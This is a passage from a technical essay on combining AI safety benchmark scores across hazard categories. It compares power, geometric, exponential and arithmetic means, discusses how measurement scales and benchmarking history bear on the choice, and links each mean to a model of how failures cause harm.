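Pasteczka reports a cruder limit for smooth generators in general. If the measure stays between −K and K over a range of scores of length L, two means can differ by at most about 3.7·K·L², so halving the range cuts the limit to a quarter.

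Variance alone does not determine how far a mean falls. Rodin (2014), in *Variance and the Inequality of Arithmetic and Geometric Means*, fixed the arithmetic mean and the variance and asked which lists have the lowest and highest geometric means. When the spread is moderate, the lowest comes from a list with a single low score and all others equal, which is the pattern of an isolated severe failure. The highest comes from a list with a single high score. Both of the following lists have an arithmetic mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.12:

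| Ten scores | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.64, one at 0.24 | 0.580 | 0.549 |
| Nine at 0.56, one at 0.96 | 0.591 | 0.584 |

A formula that subtracts a penalty for variance from the arithmetic mean would score the two lists equally, although only the first contains a failure that stands out from the rest. A list with a larger variance can even have a smaller gap between its arithmetic and geometric means. If the 0.96 in the second list rises to 1, its variance exceeds the first list's, but its geometric mean is only 0.011 below its arithmetic mean, compared with 0.020 for the first list. Martin (2025), in *How does the difference between the arithmetic and geometric mean depend on variance?*, points out that the 2020 international manual on consumer price indices is wrong to state that this gap grows with the variance. In Martin's simulations, exceptions were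 rare when the numbers came from a narrow range and more common when the range was wide.

### Trading one category against another

A developer with limited time may want to know how much a gain in a weak category is worth compared with one in a strong category. If category i improves by a small amount d, the overall mean rises by about d·f′(xᵢ)/(n·f′(M)). The denominator is the same for every category, so the relative value of two gains is the ratio of the slopes. For a power mean this is

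f′(x_low)/f′(x_high) = (x_high/x_low)^(1 − p).

Model A scores 0.10 for cyber offence and 0.99 elsewhere. With equal weights and p = 1, the exchange rate is 1, so a gain of 0.001 in cyber offence offsets a loss of 0.001 in any other category. The same gain offsets a loss of about 0.003 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0 and 0.098 at p = −1, although the last figure is only an extrapolation because the rate holds only for small changes. Unequal weights multiply the rate by the weak category's weight divided by the strong category's. For the exponential mean with equal weights, the rate is exp((x_high − x_low)/b), which is 2.4 at b = 1 and about 7,300 at b = 0.1.

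These rates apply only to small changes, because further gains in the weak category become less valuable as it improves. Once cyber offence reaches 0.50, the geometric rate against a category at 0.99 has fallen from 9.9 to 2.

A tester can calculate the exponent from a rate. Someone who would accept a loss of 0.005 in a category at 0.95 to gain 0.001 in a category at 0.50 has a rate of 5. Solving (0.95/0.50)^(1 − p) = 5 gives p ≈ −1.5. If a power mean fits the tester's preferences, a second pair of scores should give the same exponent.

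The formula also shows that power means of safety scores react strongly when a score is close to 0, but with moderate exponents they barely distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 10% one. A category scoring 0.90 fails ten times as often as one scoring 0.99, yet the rate is only 1.1 under the geometric mean and 1.21 under the harmonic mean. A rate of 10 would require an exponent of about −23.

### One total failure

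Suppose that one of n categories scores 0 and the others score 1. For p above 0, the average of the pth powers is (n − 1)/n, so the power mean is

((n − 1)/n)^(1/p).

A single category cannot pull an otherwise perfect record below this value. With ten categories, the minimum is 0.90 at p = 1, 0.81 at p = 0.5 and 0.35 at p = 0.1. With a hundred, it is 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 at the same values of p. If the other scores are imperfect, the minimum is their power mean multiplied by the same factor.

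If one category fails completely and the rest are perfect, the mean falls to a target t or below only when the exponent is at most ln(n/(n − 1))/ln(1/t), where n is the number of categories. For t = 0.50, the limit is 0.15 with ten categories and 0.0145 with a hundred. An exponent low enough for a short list can therefore be far too high for a longer one.

When the exponent p is 0 or less, the mean approaches 0 as the failing score does, no matter how many categories are in the list. If p is positive, enough good scores can hide a total failure.

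### Dilution

Under every power mean, enough good scores can hide a bad score that is above 0. If one category scores e and the other n − 1 score 1, the mean M satisfies f(M) = f(1) − [f(1) − f(e)]/n. As long as f(e) is finite, the second term approaches 0 as n grows, so M approaches 1. The generator f only controls how quickly this happens. The table shows the overall score when one category scores 0.10 and all the others score 1.

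| Mean | 10 categories | 100 categories | 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.910 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Geometric | 0.794 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Harmonic | 0.526 | 0.917 | 0.991 |
| Exponential, b = 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.559 | 0.779 |
| Power, p = −5 | 0.158 | 0.251 | 0.397 |
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With a hundred categories, even the harmonic mean ranks this model above one that scores 0.88 in every category. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean makes a clear difference when there are ten categories, but almost none when there are a hundred.

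For negative exponents, the lowest score e sets a ceiling on the mean. The average of the pth powers is at least eᵖ/n, since the other terms are positive. Raising both sides to the power 1/p, which is negative, reverses the inequality and gives

M ≤ e × n^(1/|p|).

A tester who wants the mean to stay within a factor c of the lowest score can therefore choose |p| ≥ ln n/ln c. For a factor of 2, p is −3.3 with ten categories, −6.6 with a hundred and −10 with a thousand. To stop any model with a category at or below e from scoring above a release threshold t, the tester can set c = t/e. With a hundred categories, e = 0.50 and t = 0.90, an exponent of −7.8 is enough. By the same argument, the exponential mean satisfies M ≤ e + b·ln n, so b should be at most (t − e)/ln n, or 0.087 in this example.

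Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use the power-mean rule to train decision policies that affect several groups of people. They start at the exponent where the mean is within a chosen factor of the minimum, because they don't need to search below it. They then work upward to p = 1 and keep a small set of policies, so that at every exponent at least one policy comes within that factor of the best possible result. In a public health example, three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best possible result across the whole range. The method suits people who cannot agree on an exponent, though Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can change the best policy dramatically. Testers comparing finished models could similarly report which model scores highest over each range of exponents.

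Some evaluators already let users set the exponent. In *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, Meshkov (2026) splits an AI system's answer into separate statements, has a language model give each a verdict between 0 and 1, and combines the verdicts with a power mean. A "temperature" setting moves p from −8, meant for fields such as medicine, to 12.25, meant for casual chatbots. The same setting is more lenient toward long answers. By the ceiling above, at p = −8 a single verdict of 0.3 keeps the mean at or below 0.40 in an answer with ten statements, but at or below 0.53 in one with a hundred.

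Stricter exponents did not bring Meshkov's scores closer to human judgment. On the faithfulness of 172 news summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.642 at the strict exponent p = −5.75 and 0.667 at the lenient p = 10. On relevance, the arithmetic mean did best, at 0.480. These differences are small, and they don't isolate the effect of the exponent, because the method's penalty for unsupported statements also changes with the temperature. A stray error in a news summary is also much milder than the failures a safety test looks for.

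### Averaging failure rates

Many safety benchmarks report failure rates, where higher is worse. A tester who knows that the geometric mean exposes severe failures in scores where higher is better may also apply it to failure rates, where it hides them. For example, model A's failure rates are 0.01 in nine categories and 0.90 in the tenth, while model B's are 0.12 in all ten.

| Mean of the failure rates | Model A | Model B |
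|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| Arithmetic | 0.099 | 0.12 |
| Quadratic (p = 2) | 0.285 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean makes A look more than seven times as safe as B and hides the failure in cyber offence even better than the arithmetic mean does. It is still pulled toward low numbers, but low failure rates belong to the safest categories. Halving A's cyber offence rate from 90% to 45% lowers its geometric mean by as much as halving one of the other rates from 1% to 0.5%, although the first change prevents ninety times as many failures if the categories are equally common. Even a model that always fails in nine categories has a geometric mean failure rate of 0 if it never fails in the tenth.

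Failure rates need an exponent p above 1, which makes the generator convex and puts the mean above the arithmetic mean. B overtakes A once p passes about 1.11. A failure-sensitive mean should be at or below the arithmetic mean for safety scores and at or above it for failure rates. If it isn't, the generator has been applied in the wrong direction.

Cousins (2021) reaches the same division from welfare economics in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. Cousins requires that making a quantity more equal across groups without changing its average never counts as worse. This requirement allows only power means with p at or below 1 for benefits and at or above 1 for harms.

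Subtracting each score from 1 converts a benefit into a harm. Cousins shows that, among power means suitable for benefits, only the arithmetic mean and the worst-case rules have an equivalent power mean suitable for harms under this conversion. The exponential mean, which is not a power mean, also converts exactly if the tester uses the generator exp(q/b) for a failure rate q.

The quadratic mean of failure rates differs from every power mean of safety scores. Its generator on safety scores is (1 − x)², whose Arrow-Pratt measure is 1/(1 − x). That measure is 1.1 at a score of 0.10 and 10 at 0.90, the reverse of the geometric mean's values, so neither mean is lower on every list of scores. The quadratic mean's trade-off rate is 10 between categories at 0.99 and 0.90, compared with 1.1 for the geometric mean, and 1.8 between categories at 0.50 and 0.10, compared with 5. The quadratic mean suits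 a tester who cares more about the difference between rare and occasional failures than about the difference between frequent and near-constant ones.

Dilution affects failure rates too. If one of n categories fails completely and the rest are perfect, the quadratic mean of the failure rates is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten categories and 0.10 for a hundred. A power mean of failure rates with positive p is at least the highest rate times n^(−1/p). Keeping the mean within a factor of 2 of the highest rate therefore takes an exponent of 3.3 for ten categories and 6.6 for a hundred. Safety scores need exponents of the same size, but negative.

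## Units and zero points: which means the scale of a score permits

The usual axiomatic argument for the arithmetic mean is that an average should not depend on the unit of the scores or on where their zero lies. Together with the Kolmogorov-Nagumo axioms, these two requirements rule out every other mean. They make sense for temperatures, which people measure in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but are harder to defend for a pass rate, where 0 already means the model failed every item.

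### How two axioms leave only the arithmetic mean

A mean is homogeneous if multiplying every score by a positive constant r multiplies the mean by r. It is translation invariant if adding a constant c to every score adds c to the mean.

Suppose that a quasi-arithmetic mean M with generator f is homogeneous on positive scores.

1. For a fixed r, define a second generator g(x) = f(r·x). Its mean is M(r·x₁, …, r·xₙ)/r, which by homogeneity equals M(x₁, …, xₙ). So f and g generate the same mean.

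2. Two generators give the same mean only if one is a linear function of the other. Hence f(r·x) = A(r)·f(x) + B(r), where A(r) and B(r) do not depend on x. The proof in *Means in money exchange operations* (2021) turns on the same step.

3. Shift f so that f(1) = 0, which leaves the mean unchanged. Setting x = 1 then shows that B(r) = f(r). Swapping r and x gives a second expression for f(r·x), and equating the two yields [A(r) − 1]·f(x) = [A(x) − 1]·f(r).

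4. If A(r) = 1 for every r, then f(r·x) = f(r) + f(x). The only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm, so M is the geometric mean.

5. Otherwise A(x) − 1 is a fixed nonzero multiple of f(x). Substituting this into the equation from step 2 gives A(r·x) = A(r)·A(x), so A(x) = xᵖ for some nonzero p. The generator is then a linear function of xᵖ, and M is a power mean.

The previous proof also covers translation invariance. Adding c to x multiplies eˣ by eᶜ, so a translation-invariant mean of the scores corresponds to a homogeneous mean of their exponentials, as *Explicit solutions of the invariance equation for means* (2015) points out. By the same five steps, f must be a linear function of x or of exp(k·x) for some nonzero k. That leaves the arithmetic mean and the exponential means, with b = −1/k. A positive b gives more weight to low scores, and a negative b gives more weight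 to high ones.

A mean with both properties must be both a power mean and an exponential mean, and only the arithmetic mean, with generator f(x) = x, is both. The Arrow-Pratt measure also shows this, since it is (1 − p)/x for a power mean and constant for an exponential mean. The two can be equal at every score only if both are zero, which means p = 1.

Marichal credits Nagumo with the result about power means and with the conclusion that both axioms together leave only the arithmetic mean. Mathematicians have since "proved and reproved" the result about translation, according to *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014).

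Gray and Vogt (2012) derive the arithmetic mean in *The mean* without assuming continuity or strict increase. Their axioms are homogeneity, symmetry, translation invariance and replacement (which they call condensation). For two scores, the first three axioms force the midpoint. For three, replacement allows x₁ and x₂ each to be changed to their midpoint m without changing the mean. Subtracting m from every score and dividing by x₃ − m reduces the problem to the scores 0, 0 and 1, so the mean is m + t·(x₃ − m), where t is the mean of 0, 0 and 1. This gives x₃ the weight t and the other two (1 − t)/2 each. Symmetry makes the weights equal, so t = 1/3. The same step works for longer lists.

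The proof depends on a strong version of homogeneity that also covers negative multipliers. Multiplying a safety score by −1 and adding 1 turns it into a failure rate, so under these axioms the mean failure rate must equal one minus the mean safety score. If a model scores 0 in one category and 1 in another, its failure rates are 1 and 0. These are the same numbers in a different order, so the mean must be 0.5. Someone who wants failures to count for more than successes has no reason to accept this. If homogeneity covers only positive multipliers, the minimum also satisfies all four axioms. Marichal reports that if raising a score may leave the result unchanged but can't lower it, exactly three symmetric rules satisfy both invariance axioms and replacement: the arithmetic mean, the minimum and the maximum.

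### When a change of scale is harmless

Gray and Vogt defend their axioms by saying that a measure should not depend on the units or the choice of zero point. That is a good reason only if the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Measurement theorists, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, classify scales by the changes that preserve their information. On a ratio scale, such as mass, only the unit is arbitrary. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the zero is also arbitrary. An ordinal scale allows any recoding that preserves the order, while counts allow no change without losing information.

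A statement about scores is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permissible change of scale affects whether it is true. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, gives the example of a claim that today's high temperature was five percent above yesterday's. This claim is meaningless because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. The statement "I weigh 1000 times what the Statue of Liberty weighs" is false but meaningful, because it is false in every unit.

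Applied to safety scores, the classification gives different answers for different kinds of score:

| Kind of score | Harmless changes | Quasi-arithmetic means left |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items handled safely | None | All |
| Hours an expert needs to get past the safeguards | Unit | Power means |
| Ratings with equal steps, where one step is the unit | Zero | Arithmetic and exponential |
| Ratings with equal steps and no fixed unit | Unit and zero | Arithmetic |
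| Letter grades | Any recoding that keeps the order | None |

A pass rate is one count divided by another, so both its zero and its unit are fixed. Adding 0.05 to all of a model's pass rates describes a model that passed more items, not the same results on a different scale. Neither axiom therefore follows from the scale, so the standard argument for the arithmetic mean fails for the most common kind of safety score.

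Converting shares to percentages is a harmless change of unit, and it does not rule out the exponential means either, provided the tester also converts the constant b, which is on the same scale as the scores. Model A, with nine scores of 0.99 and one of 0.10, has an exponential mean of 0.330 at b = 0.1. If the tester switches to percentages but leaves b at 0.1, the result is 10.2. With b = 10, it is 33.0, which matches the original 0.330.

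A tester could still adopt the axioms as judgments about safety. For example, they might believe that the rate at which gains in one category offset losses in another should stay the same when every score rises by 0.05. But that belief needs support from facts about harm, because the choice of units doesn't justify it.

A more serious objection is that pass rates may not measure what the tester cares about. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* notes that Stevens classed raw test scores as ordinal and thought it "of questionable propriety" to average data that give only a rank order. A tester can lower every model's pass rate by adding harder prompts, and two models that differ by 0.10 on one set may differ by 0.02 on another. If the pass rate stands for a general trait called safety, its zero and its spacing depend on which items the tester wrote. The zero is real if the pass rate stands for the share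 of a specified set of requests that the model handles safely. Testers who apply a generator to pass rates are relying on this second interpretation, so they should be able to say which requests the items represent.

### Ratings and letter grades

Ratings from 1 to 5 have an arbitrary zero, because an evaluator could equally well number the same five answers from 0 to 4. Suppose one model receives ratings of 5, 5 and 2 and another receives 4, 4 and 3. The products are 50 and 48, so the first model has the higher geometric mean. If the numbering starts from 0, the ratings become 4, 4 and 1 for the first model and 3, 3 and 2 for the second. The products are then 16 and 18, so the second model has the higher mean. If the evaluator numbered the answers from −2 to 2, the geometric mean would not be defined.

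The arithmetic mean puts the first model ahead under every numbering with equal steps. The exponential mean also ranks the models consistently, as long as b is a fixed number of rating steps. With b equal to one step, it puts the second model ahead by 3.55 to 3.00 on the original scale and by 2.55 to 2.00 when the numbers start from 0. An arbitrary zero therefore rules out the geometric and harmonic means, but a tester who wants a mean that is sensitive to failures can still use the exponential mean.

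All of this assumes that the steps are equal. Roberts shows that unequal steps can reverse which group has the higher average, using loudness ratings of two groups of machines. One group has ratings of 5, 3 and 1 and the other has 4, 4 and 2, so the second has the higher average, 3.33 against 3. Renumbering the five levels as 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100 keeps their order but gives the first group the higher average, 65 against 63.3. The same could happen with safety ratings if the difference between "harmful" and "very harmful" is much larger than the difference between "harmless" and "slightly harmful".

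No generator gives a quasi-arithmetic mean that works for letter grades. The quasi-arithmetic mean of two different grades always lies strictly between them. A recoding can keep the numbers for those two grades and change all the numbers in between. The mean would then stay the same because its two inputs are the same, although it should have moved with the rest of the scale.

Marichal reports that if a better grade may never lower the result, the only symmetric rules left are those that pick the grade at a fixed position in the sorted list, such as the median or the minimum. With an even number of grades, the tester has to choose the lower or the upper of the two middle ones as the median, because averaging them would again require numbers. The median violates replacement, so a tester who wants a cautious rule that can summarize a suite in parts has to use the lowest grade. Grades that come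 from percentages, like those in *AILuminate*, avoid the problem if the tester averages the percentages before converting them to grades.

### Moving the zero

Models A and B illustrate the effect of the zero point. Their scores are pass rates, which nobody has a good reason to shift, but suppose they were ratings on a scale with an arbitrary zero and another laboratory reported every score 2 higher. Model A would have nine scores of 2.99 and one of 2.10, and all of model B's scores would be 2.88.

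| Added to every score | Geometric mean of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.787 | 0.88 | B |
| 1 | 1.875 | 1.88 | B |
| 2 | 2.886 | 2.88 | A |

Adding a constant s to every score puts A ahead under the geometric mean once s exceeds about 1.30, and under the harmonic mean once s exceeds about 3.2. Taking the geometric mean of the shifted scores is equivalent to using the generator log(x + s) on the original scores, with an Arrow-Pratt measure of 1/(x + s). At A's bad score of 0.10, a shift of 2 lowers this measure from 10 to 0.48, which makes the mean much less sensitive to the failure. Every power mean approaches the arithmetic mean as the shift grows, so a large enough shift puts A ahead under all of them. The arithmetic and exponential means rise by the amount of the shift, so their rankings don't change.

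The choice of zero for a geometric mean affects how much a failure counts. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so taking their geometric mean requires the same choice.

### Benchmarks with separate units

Some scores have a real zero but no common unit. In the 1980s, computer scientists compared machines by their run times on several programs. To stop the longest program from dominating the average, they divided each time by a reference machine's time on the same program. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean.

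Roberts reproduces one of their examples, with run times for three machines on five programs. Lower numbers are better. (Roberts's slides treat higher numbers as better and so name different winners, but the arithmetic mean is just as inconsistent either way.)

| Machine | Arithmetic, relative to R | Arithmetic, relative to M | Geometric, relative to R | Geometric, relative to M | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
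| R | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 40,787 |
| M | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 34,362 |
| Z | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 66,708 |

Under the arithmetic mean, R is fastest when R is the reference, and M is fastest when M is. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* gives a more extreme example, in which each of two computers appears 5.05 times as fast as the other when it is the reference. The geometric mean ranks the machines in the same order under both references, because changing the reference multiplies every machine's ratio on a given program by the same factor, and so multiplies all their geometric means by a common factor.

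Fleming and Wallace also proved that only the geometric mean is reflexive, symmetric and multiplicative, where multiplicative means that F(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ) = F(x₁, …, xₙ)·F(y₁, …, yₙ). For two numbers, F(x, y)² = F(x, y)·F(y, x) by symmetry. This equals F(xy, xy) by the multiplicative property, which is xy by reflexivity, so F(x, y) is the square root of xy. The same argument works for n numbers, using the product of the n lists obtained by rotating the original.

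### The objection from total time

The main objection to the geometric mean is that its ranking can disagree with total running time. Machine Z is fastest on the geometric mean but, as the last column of the table shows, takes almost twice as long as M to run all five programs. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argued that the time needed for a given amount of work is the ultimate measure of performance, and by that standard the geometric mean is "consistently wrong".

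In Smith's example, three computers each run two programs of 100 million operations. Computer 1 takes 1 second for one program and 1,000 for the other, computer 2 takes 10 and 100, and computer 3 takes 20 for each. The total times are 1,001, 110 and 40 seconds. The geometric means of their speeds, in millions of operations per second, are 3.2, 3.2 and 5.0, so computers 1 and 2 tie even though computer 1 takes nine times as long. The arithmetic means are 50.1, 5.5 and 5.0, which puts computer 1 far ahead despite its having the longest total time. Of the three means, only the harmonic mean ranks the computers in the same order as total time, because it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time.

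Smith did not dispute that averages of ratios depend on the reference machine. Smith proposed calculating the total or the appropriate mean from the raw results first, then dividing by the reference machine's result, so that the choice of reference cannot change how the machines rank.

This remedy requires raw results that can sensibly be added. In the table above, a single program accounts for more than 96% of every machine's total time. That is fine if users run the five programs equally often. Otherwise, the total needs weights that reflect actual use, and if nobody knows how the programs will be used, there may be no total to predict. The dispute lasted for decades. John, in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, found researchers still unsure of the correct mean 14 years after Smith's paper. Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, described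 a "war of means" and proposed analyzing workloads separately from relative performance. Fleming and Wallace's argument concerns relative performance, and Smith's concerns a known workload.

### Which merging functions are meaningful

In *On the possible merging functions*, Aczél and Roberts (1989) used scale types to study which functions can merge several numerical judgments into one, given that harmless changes to the inputs must cause only a harmless change to the output. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce had introduced this principle for scientific laws in 1959.

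Suppose every input is on a ratio scale with its own unit, and the output is also on a ratio scale. Then multiplying the inputs by any positive constants r₁, …, rₙ can change the output only by multiplying it by a constant that depends on the r's. Luce showed that a continuous function with this property must be a constant times a product of powers of the inputs. Reflexivity and symmetry then make the constant 1 and every power 1/n, which gives the geometric mean. If the inputs instead share a unit but have independent zeros, the same approach leads to a weighted sum plus a constant, which reflexivity and symmetry reduce to the arithmetic mean.

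The assumption about the output's scale may seem hard to justify, since the tester constructs the output. Roberts reports that it is enough for statements of the form "this system's overall score is k times that one's" to be meaningful. *Determining merged relative scores* requires only the ranking. If multiplying each benchmark's scores by its own constant never changes which system comes first, a continuous merging function must rank systems by a product of powers of their benchmark scores.

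Neither result helps if each benchmark has its own unit and its own zero. Independent units permit only the geometric mean and independent zeros permit only the arithmetic mean, so no mean works for both. Testers create this case when they rescale each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. If they compare only models A and B, A averages 0.90 and B averages 0.10. If they add a third model that scores 0 in the nine good categories and 0.50 in cyber offence, A and B both average exactly 0.90. A's lead of 0.80 disappears, although nothing about A or B has changed.

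### Dividing by a reference model's score

Dividing each safety score by a reference model's score gives every category its own unit, so it reproduces the problem that Fleming and Wallace described. If A is the reference, B scores 0.889 in nine categories and 8.8 in cyber offence, for an arithmetic mean of 1.68 against A's 1. If B is the reference, A has the higher mean, 1.02 against 1, so each model loses when it is the reference. Dividing by A's scores makes one point in cyber offence worth 9.9 times as much as one point elsewhere, which gives that category 52% of the weight. Dividing by B's scores keeps the weights equal, because B scores the same in every category.

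The geometric mean puts B ahead by 11.8% with either reference. But this is a weak reason to use it for pass rates, because they already had a common unit before they were divided by a reference. The tester can follow Smith and average the raw scores with whichever generator suits the purpose, then divide at the end. Fleming and Wallace's argument is strong only when the raw scores are in different units, for example when one test measures hours of attacker effort and another measures the cost of an attack.

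A mean can also be consistent across references and still hide a severe failure, as the geometric mean of failure rates hides A's. Fleming and Wallace's axioms do not determine whether to average successes or failures.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, applied the geometric and harmonic means to leaderboards for language models, citing Fleming and Wallace. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the human baseline rose from 16th place to first. On its successor SuperGLUE, it rose from third to first, ahead of the model DeBERTa. The SuperGLUE change comes from the set of tasks, not the choice of mean. The published arithmetic means cover eight tasks, while the new geometric means cover ten, including two diagnostic tests on which humans did better. Humans lead on all ten tasks even with the arithmetic mean (89.4 to 88.3), and DeBERTa leads on the original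 eight even with the geometric mean (89.9 to 89.1). Shavrina and Malykh do point out a real obstacle to using the geometric mean, which cannot handle negative scores, because one of the metrics is a correlation coefficient and can be negative.

Another way to avoid the problem of units is to discard the scores and keep only the order of the models on each task. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *What are the best systems?* for benchmarks whose metrics are on different scales. Their method adds up each model's ranks across tasks, so rescaling a task has no effect. But it discards how badly a model fails, which is the most important information for safety. A ranks first in nine categories and second in one, so it beats B whether its cyber offence score is 0.87 or 0. The result also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If nine more models scored between A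 and B in cyber offence and below both everywhere else, A's ranks would add up to 20 and B's to 19, and B would come first.

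## What each mean assumes about how failures cause harm

The scale of a pass rate does not single out one mean, but a tester can choose one based on how failures lead to harm. If the harms from separate failures add up, a weighted arithmetic mean ranks models by expected harm. If any single failure is enough to cause the harm, the geometric mean of the safety scores ranks them correctly. If the harm occurs only when every safeguard fails, the geometric mean of the failure rates ranks them correctly.

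### Three models of harm

Suppose that users send requests in several hazard categories. Category i receives a share qᵢ of the requests, the model handles a share sᵢ of them safely, and each failure does harm dᵢ, in a unit that all the categories share. The expected harm per request is

q₁d₁(1 − s₁) + … + qₙdₙ(1 − sₙ).

Ranking models by this sum is the same as ranking them by a weighted arithmetic mean of their safety scores, with weights proportional to qᵢdᵢ. Each weight therefore reflects both how common and how serious the hazard is. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected harm of an answer as its severity times the probability that the user can carry out what it describes. A tester can also multiply a category's weight by that probability.

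Suppose an AI agent works through a task in several steps, and a mistake at any step leaks the same password. If the mistakes are independent and each score sᵢ is the probability of no mistake at step i, the agent finishes without a leak with probability s₁ × … × sₙ. For a fixed number of steps, the geometric mean ranks agents in the same order as this product. If the agent repeats some steps, their scores enter the product several times, which gives a geometric mean weighted by how often each step occurs.

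When safeguards are layered, a harmful answer may have to get past the model's own refusal training, an output filter and a human reviewer. If the layers fail independently, the probability that the answer reaches the user is the product of their failure rates. The geometric mean of the failure rates suits this case because one strong layer makes up for a weak one, but it hides a severe failure in a list of separate hazards.

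Take two systems with two components each. System X scores 0.99 and 0.50, and system Y scores 0.75 and 0.75.

| Harm occurs when | Probability for X | Probability for Y | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component, picked at random, fails | 0.255 | 0.25 | Y, barely |
| Either component fails | 0.505 | 0.4375 | Y |
| Both components fail | 0.005 | 0.0625 | X |

If either failure is enough to cause harm, Y avoids harm with probability 0.5625 and X with probability 0.495. If both components have to fail, Y is more than twelve times as likely as X to cause harm. A tester therefore cannot tell from the four scores which system is safer without knowing whether the components are steps or layers.

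### Counting harm once or many times

The any-failure model counts harm only once, however many failures occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average it produces one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. With ten million queries, the average rises to ten and the chance of at least one to more than 99.99%. If each output hurts a different person, harm rises about tenfold while the any-failure probability less than doubles. But if the first output publishes a weapon design that nobody can withdraw, the other nine may add little harm.

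When failures are rare, the two models of harm nearly agree. If two components fail with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002, the probability of at least one failure is 0.002998, almost exactly their sum of 0.003. The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means matters most when some score is low.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply the any-failure formula to social harms. Three AI judges rate each answer from 0 to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and the reliability of its claims. *SHARP* combines the four harm ratings h into 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄). Taking −log(1 − h) for each rating turns the product into a sum, which the method averages over 901 prompts. Averaging these logarithms is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the product of the (1 − h) terms. That geometric mean is 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose log average is 0.158, and 0.12 for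 Llama 3.1 405B, whose log average is 2.154. Abhishek and colleagues say that the ratings are not probabilities and that independence is a heuristic, so their use of the formula does not establish that harms combine this way.

### Failures that share a cause

Independence matters far more for layers, where harm requires both components to fail, than for steps, where either failure is enough. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability that at least one component fails is between 0.50 and 0.51 for X and between 0.25 and 0.50 for Y, so Y is never worse than X when the components are steps. The probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.01 for X and between 0 and 0.25 for Y. When the components are layers, Y can therefore be safer than X only if its layers fail together less than 1% of the time, compared with 6.25% if they fail independently.

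In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they always fail in the same conditions. They also checked seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes.

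Even a small weakness shared by all the layers can make total failure much more likely. Suppose each of ten layers fails 10% of the time. If one attack in a hundred defeats all ten, total failure is at least a hundred million times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently. A mean of the ten scores is the same in both cases because the individual scores are the same.

### The case for the arithmetic mean

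Expected harms add up even when failures are correlated, a property called linearity of expectation. If one jailbreak defeats a model in five categories at once, the expected total harm is still the sum of the five expected harms. This gives the arithmetic mean a large practical advantage, because a tester can use it with only the frequency and severity of each failure, without knowing how the failures are related.

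The arithmetic mean can also account for grave hazards by giving them larger weights. When requests are equally common in all ten categories, model B has lower expected harm than model A if a cyber offence failure does more than about 1.27 times as much harm as a failure in any other category.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that provides a more general argument. Someone whose choices among lotteries (options with uncertain outcomes) satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of rational choice acts as if maximizing expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Harsanyi assumed that each member of a society ranks lotteries this way, that the society does too, and that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its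 members are. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem for the competing objectives of one agent, so the "members" can just as well be hazard categories. The main idea of the proof is short:

1. By the indifference condition, overall utility depends only on the categories' utilities, so it equals F(u₁, …, uₙ) for some function F.
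2. Take two lotteries with utilities u and v, and toss a coin to choose between them. Each category's expected utility is the average of uᵢ and vᵢ, and the overall expected utility is the average of F(u) and F(v).
3. So F of the average equals the average of F. The same holds for a coin with any bias, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this.

According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, and others later gave several correct ones. The indifference condition alone allows negative weights. The weights must be positive if we also require that a gain in one category without a loss elsewhere counts as an improvement. *Measure of Morality* (2025) includes this requirement and adds impartiality between members, which makes the weights equal. Impartiality is appealing when the members are people, but not when they are hazards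 as different as insults and weapons advice.

AI researchers mostly use the theorem to combine different people's preferences, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) do in *The Sign Estimator*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the theorem requires everyone to agree on probabilities. It also argues that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the theorem as an ideal.

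### Utilities and pass rates

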